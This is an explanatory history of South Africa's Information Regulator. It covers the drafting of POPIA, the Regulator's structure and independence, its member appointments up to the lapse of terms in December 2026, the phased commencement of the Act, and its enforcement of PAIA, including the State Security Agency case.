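# The Information Regulator of South Africa: its founding under POPIA and its history to 2026

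## The law that created the Regulator and the kind of body it set up

The Information Regulator of South Africa is an independent public body that enforces two laws. One is the Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA), the country's general data-protection law, which limits what companies, government departments and other organisations may do with information about people. The other is the Promotion of Access to Information Act 2 of 2000 (PAIA), under which people can ask for records that public and private bodies hold. The Regulator has a chairperson and four other members, and a chief executive heads its staff. It investigates complaints, orders offenders to correct breaches, issues codes of conduct for particular industries and comments on bills that concern privacy. Its first members took office on 1 December 2016.

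South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* defines personal information as information relating to an identifiable living person or, where it applies, an identifiable company or other legal entity. This includes health records, identity numbers, e-mail addresses, fingerprints, opinions and private letters. The data subject is the person to whom the information relates. The responsible party is whoever decides why and how to process it, such as a bank, a hospital or a municipality. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with information, from collecting it to destroying it. Responsible parties must meet eight conditions, which require them, among other things, to collect information for a specific purpose, take no more than that purpose needs, keep it accurate and secure, and let data subjects see and correct it. The Act does not apply to household use, the Cabinet,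 the judicial work of the courts or much of journalism.

Both laws rest on the Bill of Rights in the 1996 Constitution. Section 14 gives everyone the right to privacy, including the privacy of their communications. Section 32 gives everyone a right of access to information that the state holds, and to information that private parties hold if they need it to exercise or protect their rights. The two rights can conflict, since a record that one person requests may contain another person's details.

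### Thirteen years from inquiry to signature

POPIA began as an attempt to fill a gap in PAIA. In January 2000 a joint committee of Parliament was finishing work on the Open Democracy Bill, which became PAIA. It reported that the bill covered access to personal information but not a person's power to correct or control it, and it asked the justice minister for a separate privacy law "after thorough research". The minister turned to the South African Law Reform Commission, the statutory body that advises on law reform. The Commission's *Privacy and Data Protection* (2009) records that it took up the inquiry on 17 November 2000 as Project 124.

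It found that the common law, which lets people sue over invasions of privacy, could not deal with large-scale data processing. Three statutes, including PAIA, contained only stopgap provisions. There was also a commercial motive. Since 1995, European Union law had allowed personal data to leave the Union only for countries with "adequate" protection, and the Commission warned that airlines could not send South Africa advance passenger lists for the 2010 football World Cup until the country could offer such protection.

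The work went slowly. An issue paper came out in September 2003 and drew 34 written responses. A discussion paper with a draft bill followed in October 2005. The Commission held workshops around the country, extended the deadline for comment by seven months at the public's request, and received 63 submissions. It gave the minister its final report in February 2009, according to the Mail & Guardian's *New information protection law on the cards* (2009). The minister tabled the bill on 25 August 2009, a date that comes from the South African Human Rights Commission's *Protection of Personal Information Bill* (2012). (That commission, the SAHRC, oversaw PAIA at the time.)

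A year later IAPP's *Giving effect to the right to privacy in South Africa*, written for an association of privacy professionals, told companies that the bill was "due for promulgation", three years before it was promulgated. The People's Assembly's *Protection of Personal Information Bill* (2009), a set of committee minutes, records that members of the Assembly's justice committee worried from the start that the bill's scope was too broad. The committee left the details to a technical committee of three: John Jeffery of the governing African National Congress (ANC), Dene Smuts of the Democratic Alliance and Mario Oriani-Ambrosini of the Inkatha Freedom Party (IFP).

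Jeffery explained the delay to the National Assembly on 11 September 2012, in a debate reproduced on the People's Assembly website. He called the bill the most complicated he had worked on in 13 years as a member. The committee had gone through nine drafts and 36 submissions, visited the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner, and tried to keep up with the European Union's changes to its own rules. This work explains the time the bill spent in Parliament, but more than eight of the thirteen years the law took had passed before Parliament received a bill, including nearly three before the Law Reform Commission published its first paper. Smuts told the House that "many other factors" had held the bill up, but she did not say what they were.

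Party conflict does not seem to have been one of them. The South African Human Rights Commission reported that only the IFP voted against the bill that day, but in the transcript the IFP's Oriani-Ambrosini calls it a bill "that we cannot but support", and the last speaker remarks on the lack of opposition. The second chamber, the National Council of Provinces, then had the bill for nine months. Its Select Committee on Security and Constitutional Development (2013) proposed amendments on 12 June 2013, most of them technical, and the Assembly's justice committee accepted them unanimously. The President signed the Act on 19 November 2013.

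### Choosing the kind of body

The Law Reform Commission had sorted the possible forms of oversight by how much regulation each involved. Under self-regulation, industries would write and police their own privacy rules, as many did in the United States. Under co-regulation, the Australian model, industries would write codes and a public official would approve them. Under the third form, used in Britain and New Zealand, a public authority would enforce a general statute that bound everyone. The 2005 discussion paper proposed a statute and an authority, and allowed for industry codes subordinate to them.

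Respondents disagreed about the authority. The mobile networks Vodacom and MTN, the public broadcaster, the police and the association of life insurers opposed a new one. Between them, they argued that it would be costly and slow, and would duplicate regulators that already understood their own industries. Nedbank, a large bank, supported one, arguing that going to court does not protect consumers effectively. The South African History Archive, which had used PAIA heavily, had taken six refusals of information to the High Court, and all six cases had ended in settlements. It said a commissioner could have helped the parties settle at a fraction of the cost.

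Only the US Department of Commerce argued for self-regulation as such. One respondent, Andrew Rens, saw a problem with it in South Africa, where courts award damages for breach of contract only for financial loss, so a company that broke its own privacy policy would have little to fear from its customers. The South African Law Reform Commission rejected self-regulation because it would leave large areas of processing without rules. Relying on sector regulators would have left similar gaps, since many smaller industries had no regulator.

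Deciding where to put the authority was harder. In 2007 a parliamentary committee reviewed the watchdogs established by Chapter 9 of the Constitution, including the SAHRC. It wanted no more human rights bodies and favoured an information commissioner inside the SAHRC with a ring-fenced budget. At the committee's request, the SAHRC estimated that a separate body would cost about R7.6 million and an internal commissioner about R5.6 million. The Law Reform Commission said both figures looked very low and might be unrealistic, which weakens any argument based on the R2 million difference. The SAHRC stood to gain the work but preferred a separate body with specialist staff. The SAHRC could not make binding decisions on complaints, and the Law Reform Commission added that a human rights body was "not a perfect fit" because data protection is partly a matter of consumer protection. The Public Protector,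 who investigates maladministration, was another candidate, but that office dealt only with the state.

Another question was whether one body should oversee both privacy and access to information. Some respondents thought the two duties contradicted each other and feared that an official responsible for both would favour secrecy. Canada had two separate federal commissioners, and a 2005 report to its government advised against merging them because the savings would be modest and there was "a real danger that a single commissioner would be overburdened". But the report placed the burden of proof on those who wanted to change an arrangement with two working offices, and South Africa had neither office. About half of all PAIA requests to government departments never received an answer, and a person whose request failed could in the end only go to court. Supporters of a single body also pointed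 out that two bodies would need a third party to settle their conflicts.

The Law Reform Commission favoured a single body, which it called "an expedient solution", because both laws needed an advocate. It recommended an independent "Information Protection Regulator" with a full-time chairperson and four part-time members. But it left open two alternatives. Government could place the same structure inside the SAHRC or the Public Protector's office if it wanted to save money, or it could have two full-time regulators, one for each law.

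Parliament kept the separate body and the double mandate, and dropped the word "Protection" from the name. It also borrowed from the alternative that the Commission had set aside by having one full-time member work on POPIA and another on PAIA, under section 43. This partly addresses the Canadian worry about overload. Smuts, whose party had argued for such a body during the 2007 review, called it "an enormous advance". According to the Information Regulator, the amendments to PAIA aim to make it the only body apart from the courts that can consider complaints about refused requests.

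### The design in the Act

Section 39 establishes the Regulator as a legal person with jurisdiction throughout the country, "subject only to the Constitution and to the law" and accountable to the National Assembly. Parliament reached that wording in stages. The bill the minister introduced, the Parliament of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Bill* (2009), was weaker than the Law Reform Commission's draft in one respect, because it left out nomination by a committee. Parliament restored committee nomination and then moved several other powers away from ministers.

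| | Law Reform Commission's draft, 2009 | Bill as introduced, 2009 | Act, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | A committee nominates, the Assembly approves | Parliament approves | An Assembly committee nominates, the Assembly approves |
| Full-time members | Chairperson only | Chairperson only | Chairperson and at least two others |
| Extra members | President may add them | President may add them | No such power |
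| Staff | Public servants | Public servants | The Regulator's own employees |
| Outsiders on its committees | Minister appoints | Minister appoints | The Regulator appoints |

Under section 41, at least one member must have experience as a practising lawyer or law professor, and the others need expertise relevant to the Regulator's work. Public servants, members of Parliament, people who hold office in or work for a political party, and anyone with a conviction for dishonesty may not serve. A committee of the Assembly nominates candidates, and a majority of all the Assembly's members must approve them before the President appoints them. Terms last up to five years, and the Act does not limit how many a member may serve.

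Under section 40, the Regulator must educate the public, monitor and enforce compliance, handle complaints, mediate, do research, issue codes of conduct and co-operate with authorities abroad. It may assess an organisation's handling of personal information on its own initiative. It must report to Parliament within five months of the end of each financial year.

Jeffery explained to the Assembly how enforcement would work. A breach of the conditions is not in itself a crime. If someone complains and the Regulator finds against the responsible party, it can issue an enforcement notice, which is an order to correct the breach. The responsible party can then comply or appeal to the High Court, and commits an offence only by ignoring the notice. There are a few exceptions, the best known being unlawful dealing in bank account numbers.

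Oriani-Ambrosini objected to the law's breadth. He argued that a law with so many obligations, applying to everyone, would put most South Africans in breach from the first day and leave the Regulator to decide whom to pursue. He had wanted the law to apply only in sectors that had adopted a code. His colleagues disagreed, and his proposal would have left data subjects unprotected in any industry that delayed adopting one. But he was right about the Regulator's discretion. It has to choose its cases because it oversees the whole economy and the whole state, so it matters who can put pressure on it.

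Section 50 also creates some separation within the Regulator by providing for an Enforcement Committee, which considers cases and makes recommendations. Its chairperson must be a judge, or a magistrate, advocate or attorney with at least ten years' experience. At least one member of the Regulator sits on the committee but may not take part when the Regulator decides on its recommendation.

Under section 47, the Regulator sets up its own administration and appoints a chief executive officer, who runs the office and answers for its spending. Under section 52, Parliament votes the money that "may be necessary" for the Regulator's work each year, and the Regulator may also keep certain fees. The Auditor-General audits the accounts annually.

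### How independent is it?

The members are well protected against dismissal. A member can be removed only for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence, and only after a committee of the Assembly has made that finding and the Assembly has voted for removal. The President cannot start this process, but may suspend a member once the committee's proceedings have begun, and must remove the member if the Assembly votes for it. People who act for the Regulator in good faith are immune from civil and criminal liability. No minister has to approve the Regulator's programme of work, although the 2005 draft would have required this.

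The appointment process is a limited safeguard, because a party with more than half the seats, as the ANC had in 2013, could choose all five members without votes from any other party. The Regulator also lacks the constitutional status of the Chapter 9 institutions, which some respondents to the Law Reform Commission had wanted it to have. It exists under an ordinary statute, which Parliament can amend by a simple majority.

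Ministers have a say in several practical matters. The justice minister sets the members' pay "in consultation with" the finance minister, a phrase that South African lawyers usually read as requiring agreement. A full-time member who wants other paid work needs the justice minister's written consent. The Regulator must consult the finance minister about its staff and their pay, and must act in consultation with that minister when it hires temporary experts, a rule that also covers the outside members of the Enforcement Committee. These powers do not let a minister dictate the result of a case, but they are awkward because the justice and finance departments are responsible parties, and the Regulator has to police how they handle personal information.

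Funding is the greatest weakness in the Regulator's independence. Section 52 sets no formula or minimum, and it gives the Regulator no procedure for submitting its own estimate of its needs to the Assembly. "Necessary" funding is therefore whatever is provided in the annual budget, which the finance minister prepares. The Law Reform Commission had recorded a warning about this from the Western Cape's provincial administration, which asked for a detailed costing before enactment and cited PAIA as a law already short of funds. The Commission also observed in its report that a regulator's independence depends as much on appointment and financing as on formal lines of authority.

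Sections 41 and 42 of the Act also set no date by which the Assembly must begin looking for members, and they do not allow members whose terms have expired to stay on until their successors take office.

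## Appointing the members and building the office

The National Assembly has begun five rounds of appointments to the Regulator since 2015. Only the 2021 round filled every seat on time, and the others left seats empty. The latest round was still unfinished in the first week of December 2026, and during it the Regulator was left with too few members to hold a meeting.

### How a round works

In section 41 of POPIA, the Parliament of South Africa required only nomination, approval and appointment. The Assembly's justice committee, which does the nominating, has added steps of its own. Its call for candidates in Parliament of South Africa's *Nominations/Applications* (2026) and its June report in Parliament of South Africa's *Announcements, Tablings and Committee Reports* (2026) describe a round that runs roughly as follows:

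1. The Assembly receives a request to fill the vacancies and refers it to the committee.
2. The committee advertises the posts. Anyone may apply or nominate someone else, but a nominee must accept in writing. Candidates also state whether they could serve full-time, part-time or either.
3. Parliament puts the list of candidates and their CVs on its website, without their personal details, and invites comment on their suitability.
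4. The committee draws up a shortlist. The people on it undergo screening and a check of their academic qualifications.
5. The committee interviews them and recommends one for each post, specifying who would serve full-time.
6. The Assembly votes. It has 400 seats, so at least 201 members must vote in favour, however many attend.
7. The President makes the appointments.

POPIA does not mention advertisements or public comment, but Parliament would take a legal risk if it dropped them. The Constitutional Court found the appointment of five members of the Commission for Gender Equality invalid because Parliament had not allowed reasonable public involvement. Parliament had to repeat the appointment process (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

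### Three years without members

The President signed POPIA in November 2013, and the sections that allowed appointments came into force in April 2014, but the first members took office only in December 2016. The appointments were delayed at first because the Justice Department and the Treasury took until 2015 to agree on the members' pay grade. The technology news site ITWeb reported that John Jeffery, by then deputy justice minister, expected the Speaker to be sent a letter soon afterwards asking her to begin the appointment process.

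The next delay, in which the Treasury had no part, came between the nominations and the shortlist. Candidates' names were in by 14 August 2015, according to ITWeb's *POPI held up again*, which accused Parliament of "dragging its feet". Eight months later, on 13 April 2016, the committee announced its shortlist of ten, according to LexBlog's *Prepare for POPI regulator shortlist* (2016).

The analyst Adrian Schofield told ITWeb in 2016 that, in the meantime, organisations had nowhere to register their information officers, the people responsible for compliance, and data subjects had nowhere to complain. John Giles of the law firm Michalsons said that people, often poor people, were losing money and having their identities stolen while Parliament delayed. Schofield acknowledged that nobody would ever know how many people the delay had harmed.

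### The vote on Pansy Tlakula

The committee had received 39 nominations. It interviewed the ten shortlisted candidates in May 2016 and recommended five, with Pansy Tlakula as chairperson, according to Parliament of South Africa's *Parliament recommends candidates for Information Regulator, SAHRC and NCCS*. *New InfoReg leadership as Tlakula’s term ends* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes Tlakula's career. She is an advocate who was a member of the SAHRC from 1995 to 2002, then ran the administration of the Independent Electoral Commission (IEC), and chaired the IEC from 2011 to 2014. She was also special rapporteur on freedom of expression and access to information at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which gave her direct experience of half of the Regulator's work.

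The opposition's objection concerned the lease of the IEC's head office in Centurion, near Pretoria. BusinessLIVE's *Top information watchdog post for former IEC chairwoman Pansy Tlakula* put the lease at R320 million. Thuli Madonsela, then Public Protector, found that Tlakula had broken procurement rules and had a conflict of interest from an undisclosed business relationship. The National Treasury found that the procurement process had not been fair, transparent or cost-effective, and that Tlakula had not properly guided the people involved. Several parties took her to court before the May 2014 election, and she resigned later that year.

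At her interview, TechCentral reported, Tlakula told MPs that she had "never been found guilty". She had consistently denied any part in corruption and said she had gained nothing from the lease. That was an answer to a charge of corruption, but it left the findings about procurement rules and the undisclosed relationship standing. These were relevant to a job that involved setting up a new public office, although the Act limits the risk by making the chief executive, and not the chairperson, answerable for the Regulator's spending.

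Her supporters mostly argued that she had already suffered for her mistake. Nqabayomzi Kwankwa of the United Democratic Movement (UDM) said she had faced the consequences and asked, "Where is she supposed to work? Must she leave South Africa?" His party's position carried some weight because its leader, Bantu Holomisa, had lodged the original complaint about the lease. Themba Godi, from another small party, said she had served the country well. Outside Parliament, Giles said people dwelt on her departure from the IEC and overlooked an impressive record.

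The Assembly first voted on the list of five on 26 May 2016. Polity's *Info regulator vote postponed* (2016) reports that 198 members supported the list and 59 opposed it, leaving the motion three votes short of the 201 it needed. The ANC had a clear majority in the Assembly, and Daily Maverick blamed the party's chief whip for failing to get enough of its members into the chamber. Glynnis Breytenbach of the Democratic Alliance (DA) complained that the shortlist contained only ANC choices and that the committee had ignored the opposition's suggestions. But according to Daily Maverick, neither the DA nor the two smaller parties that voted with it had proposed a candidate at the shortlisting meeting.

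Parliament then rose for the local elections of 3 August, so the second vote took place only on 7 September. This time the list passed by 226 votes to 111. Polity's *Former IEC head Tlakula gets nod for information regulator top post* (2016) records that only the ANC and the UDM supported it. Veronica Mente of the Economic Freedom Fighters, which had missed the first vote because of a suspension, said that leaders guilty of misconduct should spend at least five years in "rehabilitation" before returning to public office. Her colleague Floyd Shivambu pointed out that the opposition objected to only one candidate, and that the other four had suffered as a result.

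The 201-vote requirement therefore delayed the ANC by about fifteen weeks, and only because too few of its members had turned up. The party did not have to find a chairperson whom the larger opposition parties could accept.

President Jacob Zuma announced the appointments on 26 October, with effect from 1 December, for five years. Information Regulator (2017) sets out how the five divided the work:

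| Member | Capacity | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Pansy Tlakula | Full-time, chairperson | Whole mandate |
| Lebogang Stroom-Nzama | Full-time | PAIA |
| Collen Weapond | Full-time | POPIA |
| Tana Pistorius | Part-time | Both laws |
| Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze | Part-time | Both laws |

When Jeffery introduced the members to the press in February 2017, Tlakula said the Regulator had to protect privacy and access to information equally, or one part of its mandate would gain prominence over the other. Respondents to the Law Reform Commission had raised the same worry about giving both jobs to a single body.

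### From five people to an office

According to the Information Regulator's *President Appoints Members of the Regulator for a New Term* (2021), the members began work at Sangro House, a Justice Department building in Pretoria, with "nothing more than the copies of POPIA and PAIA". Snail ka Mtuze later recalled that they had no office, staff or budget. Starting there was awkward because the Regulator would have to police the department that housed it.

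The members could borrow officials from the public service, but section 47 of the Act limited each secondment to 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more. The Regulator could offer its own employees only pay and benefits consistent with those in the rest of the public sector. It also needed a chief executive early on, since the Act bars members from acting in the post.

By December 2021 the Regulator had filled all its executive posts, with Mosalanyane Mosala as chief executive, and the original team of five had grown to a staff of 84. Its enforcement powers had taken effect only five months earlier, so the first members had spent more than four and a half years of their five-year term preparing for work they could barely begin before the term ended.

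It is less clear how much the office has grown since then. In a tribute to Tlakula in December 2026, Snail ka Mtuze said that she had built a regulator with "over 84 staff". This is almost certainly the 2021 figure, so it is neither a current headcount nor evidence that staffing kept pace with the new duties.

The Regulator also moved out of the department's building. By April 2021 it had an address in Braampark, Johannesburg, although it still gave the public an e-mail address on the Justice Department's domain (Information Regulator, 2021). By 2025 it had moved to an office park in Woodmead, in the north of the city.

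### Replacements and renewed terms

Pistorius was the first member to leave. The Regulator dates her resignation to September 2020 and attributes it to her family's relocation. However, the Parliament of South Africa's *Report of the Portfolio Committee on Justice and Correctional Services* (2020) shows that on 20 November 2019 the committee received the President's request to replace her. She may have given notice long before she left. If the seat was already empty when the request arrived, it stayed empty for a year.

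The committee received 25 nominations and shortlisted five people, according to SAnews' *President appoints Alison Tilley to the Information Regulator*. It chose Alison Tilley, a Cape Town attorney who had helped to develop the POPIA bill as a member of the Law Reform Commission's project committee. She had also worked at the Open Democracy Advice Centre, which worked on access to information and whistleblowing. There was no conflict like that of 2016. The Assembly approved her unanimously on 3 November 2020, according to ITWeb's *Information Regulator welcomes new member* (2020), and she took office as a part-time member on 1 December.

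A replacement normally serves only the rest of the previous member's term, which in this case was one year, but Tilley's term ran for five years. As a result, one member's term no longer ended on the same day as those of the other four.

Those four terms expired on 30 November 2021. The call for nominations had gone out in July, and the committee received 29 names. It asked the candidates to complete a questionnaire with disclosures, and in November it interviewed eight, including Tlakula, Weapond and Stroom-Nzama, according to Creamer Media's *Justice and Correctional Services Committee recommends four for Information Regulator vacancies* (2021). President Cyril Ramaphosa gave all three a second term from 1 December. Snail ka Mtuze did not stand again, and Mfana Gwala, a lawyer with experience of constitutional and procurement cases, took his part-time seat.

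### Down to three members

Weapond resigned during his second term. The Information Regulator's *Amendment of the Regulations Relating to the Protection of Personal Information, 2018* (2025), dated 17 April 2025, still listed him as a member. By 18 September the committee had received a request to fill his seat and that of Tilley, whose term was due to end on 30 November 2025.

The committee took more than six months to shortlist ten people, whom it named on 8 April 2026. Tilley's seat had by then been empty for four months. Breytenbach urged her colleagues not to repeat the two-year selection of the Deputy Public Protector. The committee planned interviews for 5 May but held them on 9 and 10 June, with seven candidates. On 18 June it unanimously recommended Nomagcina Mtshontshi for the full-time seat and Tilley for another part-time term. The Assembly agreed five days later, nine months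 after the request.

For much of that time the Regulator had three members: Tlakula, Stroom-Nzama and Gwala. The Act sets the quorum at three, so they could hold an ordinary meeting if all of them attended. However, Joburg ETC's *Justice Committee Shortlists 10 Candidates for Crucial Information Regulator Roles*, drawing on the news site IOL, reported that the Regulator could not hold meetings because it lacked a quorum.

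Only two of the three members could have decided on an Enforcement Committee recommendation, however, because the member who sits on the committee has no say in the Regulator's decision. On a plain reading of sections 50 and 51, the Regulator therefore needs at least four members to act on these recommendations, which may be what the report about the quorum meant.

### The lapse of 30 November 2026

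The remaining three members' terms were due to end on 30 November 2026, as Parliament had known for five years. Xola Nqola, the committee's chairperson, had said in April that the committee would have to interview candidates for those seats before then. Tlakula wrote to the Assembly asking it to start the process, and the committee advertised two full-time posts and one part-time post, with applications due by 31 August.

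The justice committee received 46 nominations and applications, more than in any earlier round, according to PressPortal's *South Africa Justice Committee Recommends Three Candidates for Information Regulator Appointments* (2026). Three candidates withdrew. The committee published the list for comment and shortlisted six people, one of whom withdrew before the interviews. In the last week of November, it interviewed the remaining five for three posts, fewer candidates per post than in 2016, 2021 or June 2026.

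On 1 December, the day after the three terms lapsed, the committee recommended Stroom-Nzama as chairperson, Siya Seer Hlongwa as a full-time member and Keletso Lesego Lefothane as a part-time member. The Assembly still had to vote on the names, and the President had to make the appointments. Some press coverage described Stroom-Nzama as Tlakula's replacement, but on 7 December Mzekandaba quoted the Regulator's spokesperson, Nomzamo Zondi, as saying it was "uncertain" when Stroom-Nzama would start because the process was not complete.

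Until the President acts, Mtshontshi and Tilley are the only members. Two members are not a quorum, so they cannot pass the resolution needed to decide on a recommendation from the Enforcement Committee, or any other resolution. The staff can continue daily administration and use any powers that the members have already delegated to the chief executive. In 2020, four weeks passed between the Assembly's vote on Tilley and her first day in office, so the gap could last into January.

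The Assembly could have avoided this by starting a few weeks earlier. A more lasting solution would be to let members stay on until their successors take office, or to stagger the terms so that no more than two end together. The committee recommended full five-year terms for Mtshontshi and Tilley, which would end at a different time from the other three members' terms. But if those three terms again end on the same day, the Regulator will again be left with two members.

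The chief executive is changing at the same time, with Mosala retiring at the end of December 2026 and Tshepo Boikanyo taking over on 4 January 2027. Boikanyo, an advocate, is the Regulator's executive for POPIA and previously headed the office of the judge who oversees the Hawks, the police unit for serious crime. The Regulator announced his appointment on 24 November, six days before it lost its quorum. Under the Act, the Regulator chooses its chief executive, so if it had not decided by then, the choice would have had to wait for the new members.

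## Switching on the powers and adding duties

POPIA became law when the President signed it in November 2013, but for the time being nobody had to obey it. In section 115, the Parliament of South Africa let the President choose the starting date by proclamation, a formal notice in the Government Gazette, and allowed different provisions to start on different dates. A provision has no legal effect until its date arrives. POPIA came into force in three stages:

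| Date | Sections | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2014 | 1; 39 to 54; 112 and 113 | Definitions, the Regulator itself, the power to make regulations |
| 1 July 2020 | 2 to 38; 55 to 109; 111; 114(1) to (3) | Conditions for processing, information officers, prior authorisation, codes of conduct, direct marketing, complaints, penalties, fees, the transition year |
| 30 June 2021 | 110; 114(4) | Amendments to other laws, and the transfer of PAIA from the SAHRC |

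President Zuma proclaimed the first stage in the South African Presidency's *Commencement of Section 1, Part A of Chapter 5* (2014). It brought into force only the provisions a new regulator needed to exist and to write regulations.

The Regulator published its regulations on 14 December 2018, two years after its members took office. They set out practical details, such as Regulation 4's requirement that organisations have a compliance framework and assess how their processing affects personal information. But the main sections of the Act had not yet taken effect, so the regulations had little to apply to. The legislation database Acts Online lists a separate 2021 notice that brought the regulations into force.

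### Waiting for "operational readiness"

More than six years passed between the first stage and the second. The South African Presidency's June 2020 statement, *Commencement of certain sections of the Protection of Personal Information Act*, attributes the delay to the many provisions that required "a state of operational readiness" at the Regulator. This made some sense, because a right to complain would be of little use if the Regulator had no staff to handle complaints.

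However, the Act already allowed time for preparation. Section 114(1) gives everyone a year from the section's commencement to bring their processing into line, so the Regulator could expect few enforceable complaints in that year. President Ramaphosa could have started this grace period when the regulations came out in December 2018, leaving the Regulator until the end of 2019 to get ready. It would have had to deal with matters such as codes of conduct and exemptions sooner, but these were a small part of its work.

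During the wait, people had to rely on the older law, which Naude and Papadopoulos described in *Data protection in South Africa* (2016). A person could ask a court to stop the misuse of their information or to award damages, but had to show that the processing was both harmful and unreasonable. The common law also did little for people who did not know that anyone held their information, and it gave no general right to have errors corrected.

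Four statutes filled some of the gaps. PAIA let people see records about themselves, the National Credit Act protected credit information, and a third law restricted the interception of communications. The fourth, on electronic transactions, contained nine privacy principles, but they were voluntary and few companies adopted them. Given the remaining gaps, Naude and Papadopoulos suggested that the government might have a constitutional duty to act quickly. Nobody has measured the harm that an earlier start would have prevented.

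### The transition year, for one firm

Suppose that in 2019 a furniture shop held the names, identity numbers and payment records of customers who had bought on credit. Its duties changed as follows:

| From | What the shop owed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Nothing under POPIA's conditions. It had to keep credit information confidential under the National Credit Act, and customers could ask for their records under PAIA. |
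| 1 July 2020 | POPIA's conditions were in force, but the shop had a year to make its processing conform. This included its old records, because storing information counts as processing. |
| 1 July 2021 | Full compliance. The shop needed a lawful reason to keep each record, proper security and a registered information officer. It had to report any security compromise. |
| 1 February 2022 | If it planned processing that needed prior authorisation, it had to wait for the Regulator's clearance. |

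Most of POPIA commenced on 1 July 2020, and the transition year ended in mid-2021. Ntsumbedzeni Nemasisi, the Regulator's executive for PAIA, explained this to the radio station OFM in *Information Regulator explains deferment of prior authorisation deadline*. Many accounts instead say the Act came into force on 1 July 2021, and ITWeb repeated this as recently as November 2026. The Regulator may have added to the confusion in June 2021, when it described its POPIA enforcement powers as "less than ten (10) days away". The enforcement sections had been in force for almost a year, but the Regulator could make little use of them while organisations still had time to comply.

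The Regulator postponed one duty beyond July 2021. Under section 57, an organisation needs the Regulator's prior authorisation for certain risky kinds of processing, including credit reporting and some transfers of sensitive information abroad. A furniture shop, for example, would need it to link its customers' identity numbers to another company's records for a new purpose. Under section 58(2), the organisation may not process the information while the Regulator considers the matter.

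Section 58(2) could have forced companies to suspend existing work on 1 July 2021. Business Unity South Africa, an employers' body, wrote to the Regulator on 29 May asking for more time to comply with section 57 and received an answer on 17 June, according to RMI (2021), a motor-trade association. The Information Regulator's *Amendment of Notice* (2021) moved the start of section 58(2) to 1 February 2022. Companies could therefore keep processing while their applications were pending, according to the law firm Webber Wentzel's *Information Regulator extends commencement date for POPIA prior authorisation*. The rest of POPIA kept its original deadline.

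### Taking over PAIA

PAIA had been in force since 2001, and the SAHRC's role in it was mostly to educate and monitor. It published a guide to the law, trained officials, recommended reforms and reported to the National Assembly every year. Because it could not make binding decisions, anyone refused information by a government department or municipality had to appeal within that body and then go to court. Anyone refused by a private company had to go straight to court, as there was no internal appeal.

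The Presidency scheduled the transfer for a year after the rest of POPIA took effect so that the SAHRC could finish its work under sections 83 and 84 of PAIA and the Regulator could prepare to take over. Since the transfer, requesters have been able to complain to the Regulator or go directly to court, as the technology site htxt reported in June 2021. Requesters who can appeal internally must do so before complaining to the Regulator.

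Tlakula (2024) explained in *Information Regulator Shares Outcomes of Complaints Investigated and Assessments Conducted* that the Regulator can try to settle the complaint or investigate it. If it investigates, the case goes through the Enforcement Committee to the members, as under POPIA. Their enforcement notice may order the body to release records or take other steps by a deadline. The Regulator can also assess a body's general compliance without a complaint, but it can investigate a particular refusal only if the requester or an affected third party complains.

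An enforcement notice under PAIA is weaker in practice than a court order, although Tlakula said that it "has the effect of" one. An information officer who ignores a notice commits an offence and faces a fine or up to three years in prison, but the Regulator has to lay a charge with the police and wait for a prosecution. Unlike POPIA, PAIA does not let the Regulator impose an administrative fine.

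The Regulator was slow to issue orders under the new route. It set up its Enforcement Committee only in August 2022. According to Michalsons' *PAIA enforcement notice*, the first PAIA notice went to Risa Audio Visual Licensing (RAV), a music-licensing company. The Information Regulator's *Enforcement Notices* dates it to 24 May 2023, almost two years after the handover.

In that case, Clive Hardwick's company had requested records of the royalties paid for broadcasts of music by Bula Records. The Regulator held a public hearing and ordered RAV to release everything requested. RAV said it intended to challenge the order, but one of its members, the record company Gallo, then handed over the records.

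### The PAIA record in numbers

The Information Regulator's *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) records 340 complaints under PAIA that year, 214 against public bodies and 126 against private ones. The Regulator reported resolving all of them on time, but it appears to count a complex complaint as complete once the investigation ends, so some requesters may still have been waiting for an answer. It sent eight investigation reports to the Enforcement Committee that year. For the three PAIA notices listed in the annual report, the members took about five to eight and a half months from referral to decision.

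A referral to the committee is sometimes enough to get a body to release records. The report lists four PAIA matters that ended without a notice. In three, the body released the records, and in the fourth, the parties accepted the investigators' findings.

The Regulator also assessed 108 organisations in 2023/24 for general compliance with PAIA. PAIA requires, among other things, a manual that tells the public what records a body holds and how to request them. All 27 companies assessed that were listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange (JSE) generally complied. Only six of 27 provincial departments had manuals that met the requirements, and none of the 13 political parties assessed that were represented in Parliament complied fully. In 2024/25 the Regulator assessed another 80 organisations.

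Public bodies must also report each year on the requests they receive and how they answer them. The figures below come from the Information Regulator's *Strategic Plan 2025/26* (2025) and two articles by the compliance company Moonstone, Moonstone's *Information Regulator turns to SAPS over PAIA non-compliance* and Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026):

| Reporting year | Public bodies that reported, out of 853 | Municipalities that reported, out of 257 |
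|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 278 (33%) | – |
| 2024/25 | 358 (42%) | 69 (27%) |
| 2025/26 | 417 (49%) | 91 (35%) |

Private bodies filed 34,460 reports for 2023/24, about 2% of the two million registered, and 91,096 for 2024/25.

Reporting has increased, but these figures measure only whether bodies file their reports. A body can file on time and still refuse every request. Because half the public bodies do not report, it is hard to tell whether departments still leave as many requests unanswered as they did before the Regulator existed.

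### The State Security Agency case

In June 2022 Pieter-Louis Myburgh, an investigative journalist at Daily Maverick, asked the State Security Agency (SSA), South Africa's civilian intelligence service, for records of its payments to the African News Agency between 2015 and 2019. The news agency belonged to the media owner Iqbal Survé. The records could show whether the SSA had paid for favourable coverage of Jacob Zuma, who was president for most of that period.

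Myburgh did not get the records and complained to the Regulator. The Regulator's staff investigated and referred the matter to the Enforcement Committee on 4 September 2023. The SSA argued that releasing the records could obstruct justice, expose a confidential source in a continuing investigation and endanger national security. The Regulator found that the SSA had proved none of these claims. *SSA ordered to release financial records for services it received* (Goba, 2024) reported that the members issued an enforcement notice in August 2024, a little over two years after the request.

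The SSA did not comply and decided to challenge the notice in court, according to Moonstone's *Regulator battles for data privacy*. In November 2025, more than three years after Myburgh's request, Tlakula announced that the Regulator had laid a criminal complaint against the SSA's former acting director-general. A conviction might make other officials more careful, but it would punish someone who had left the post and would not in itself give Myburgh the records.

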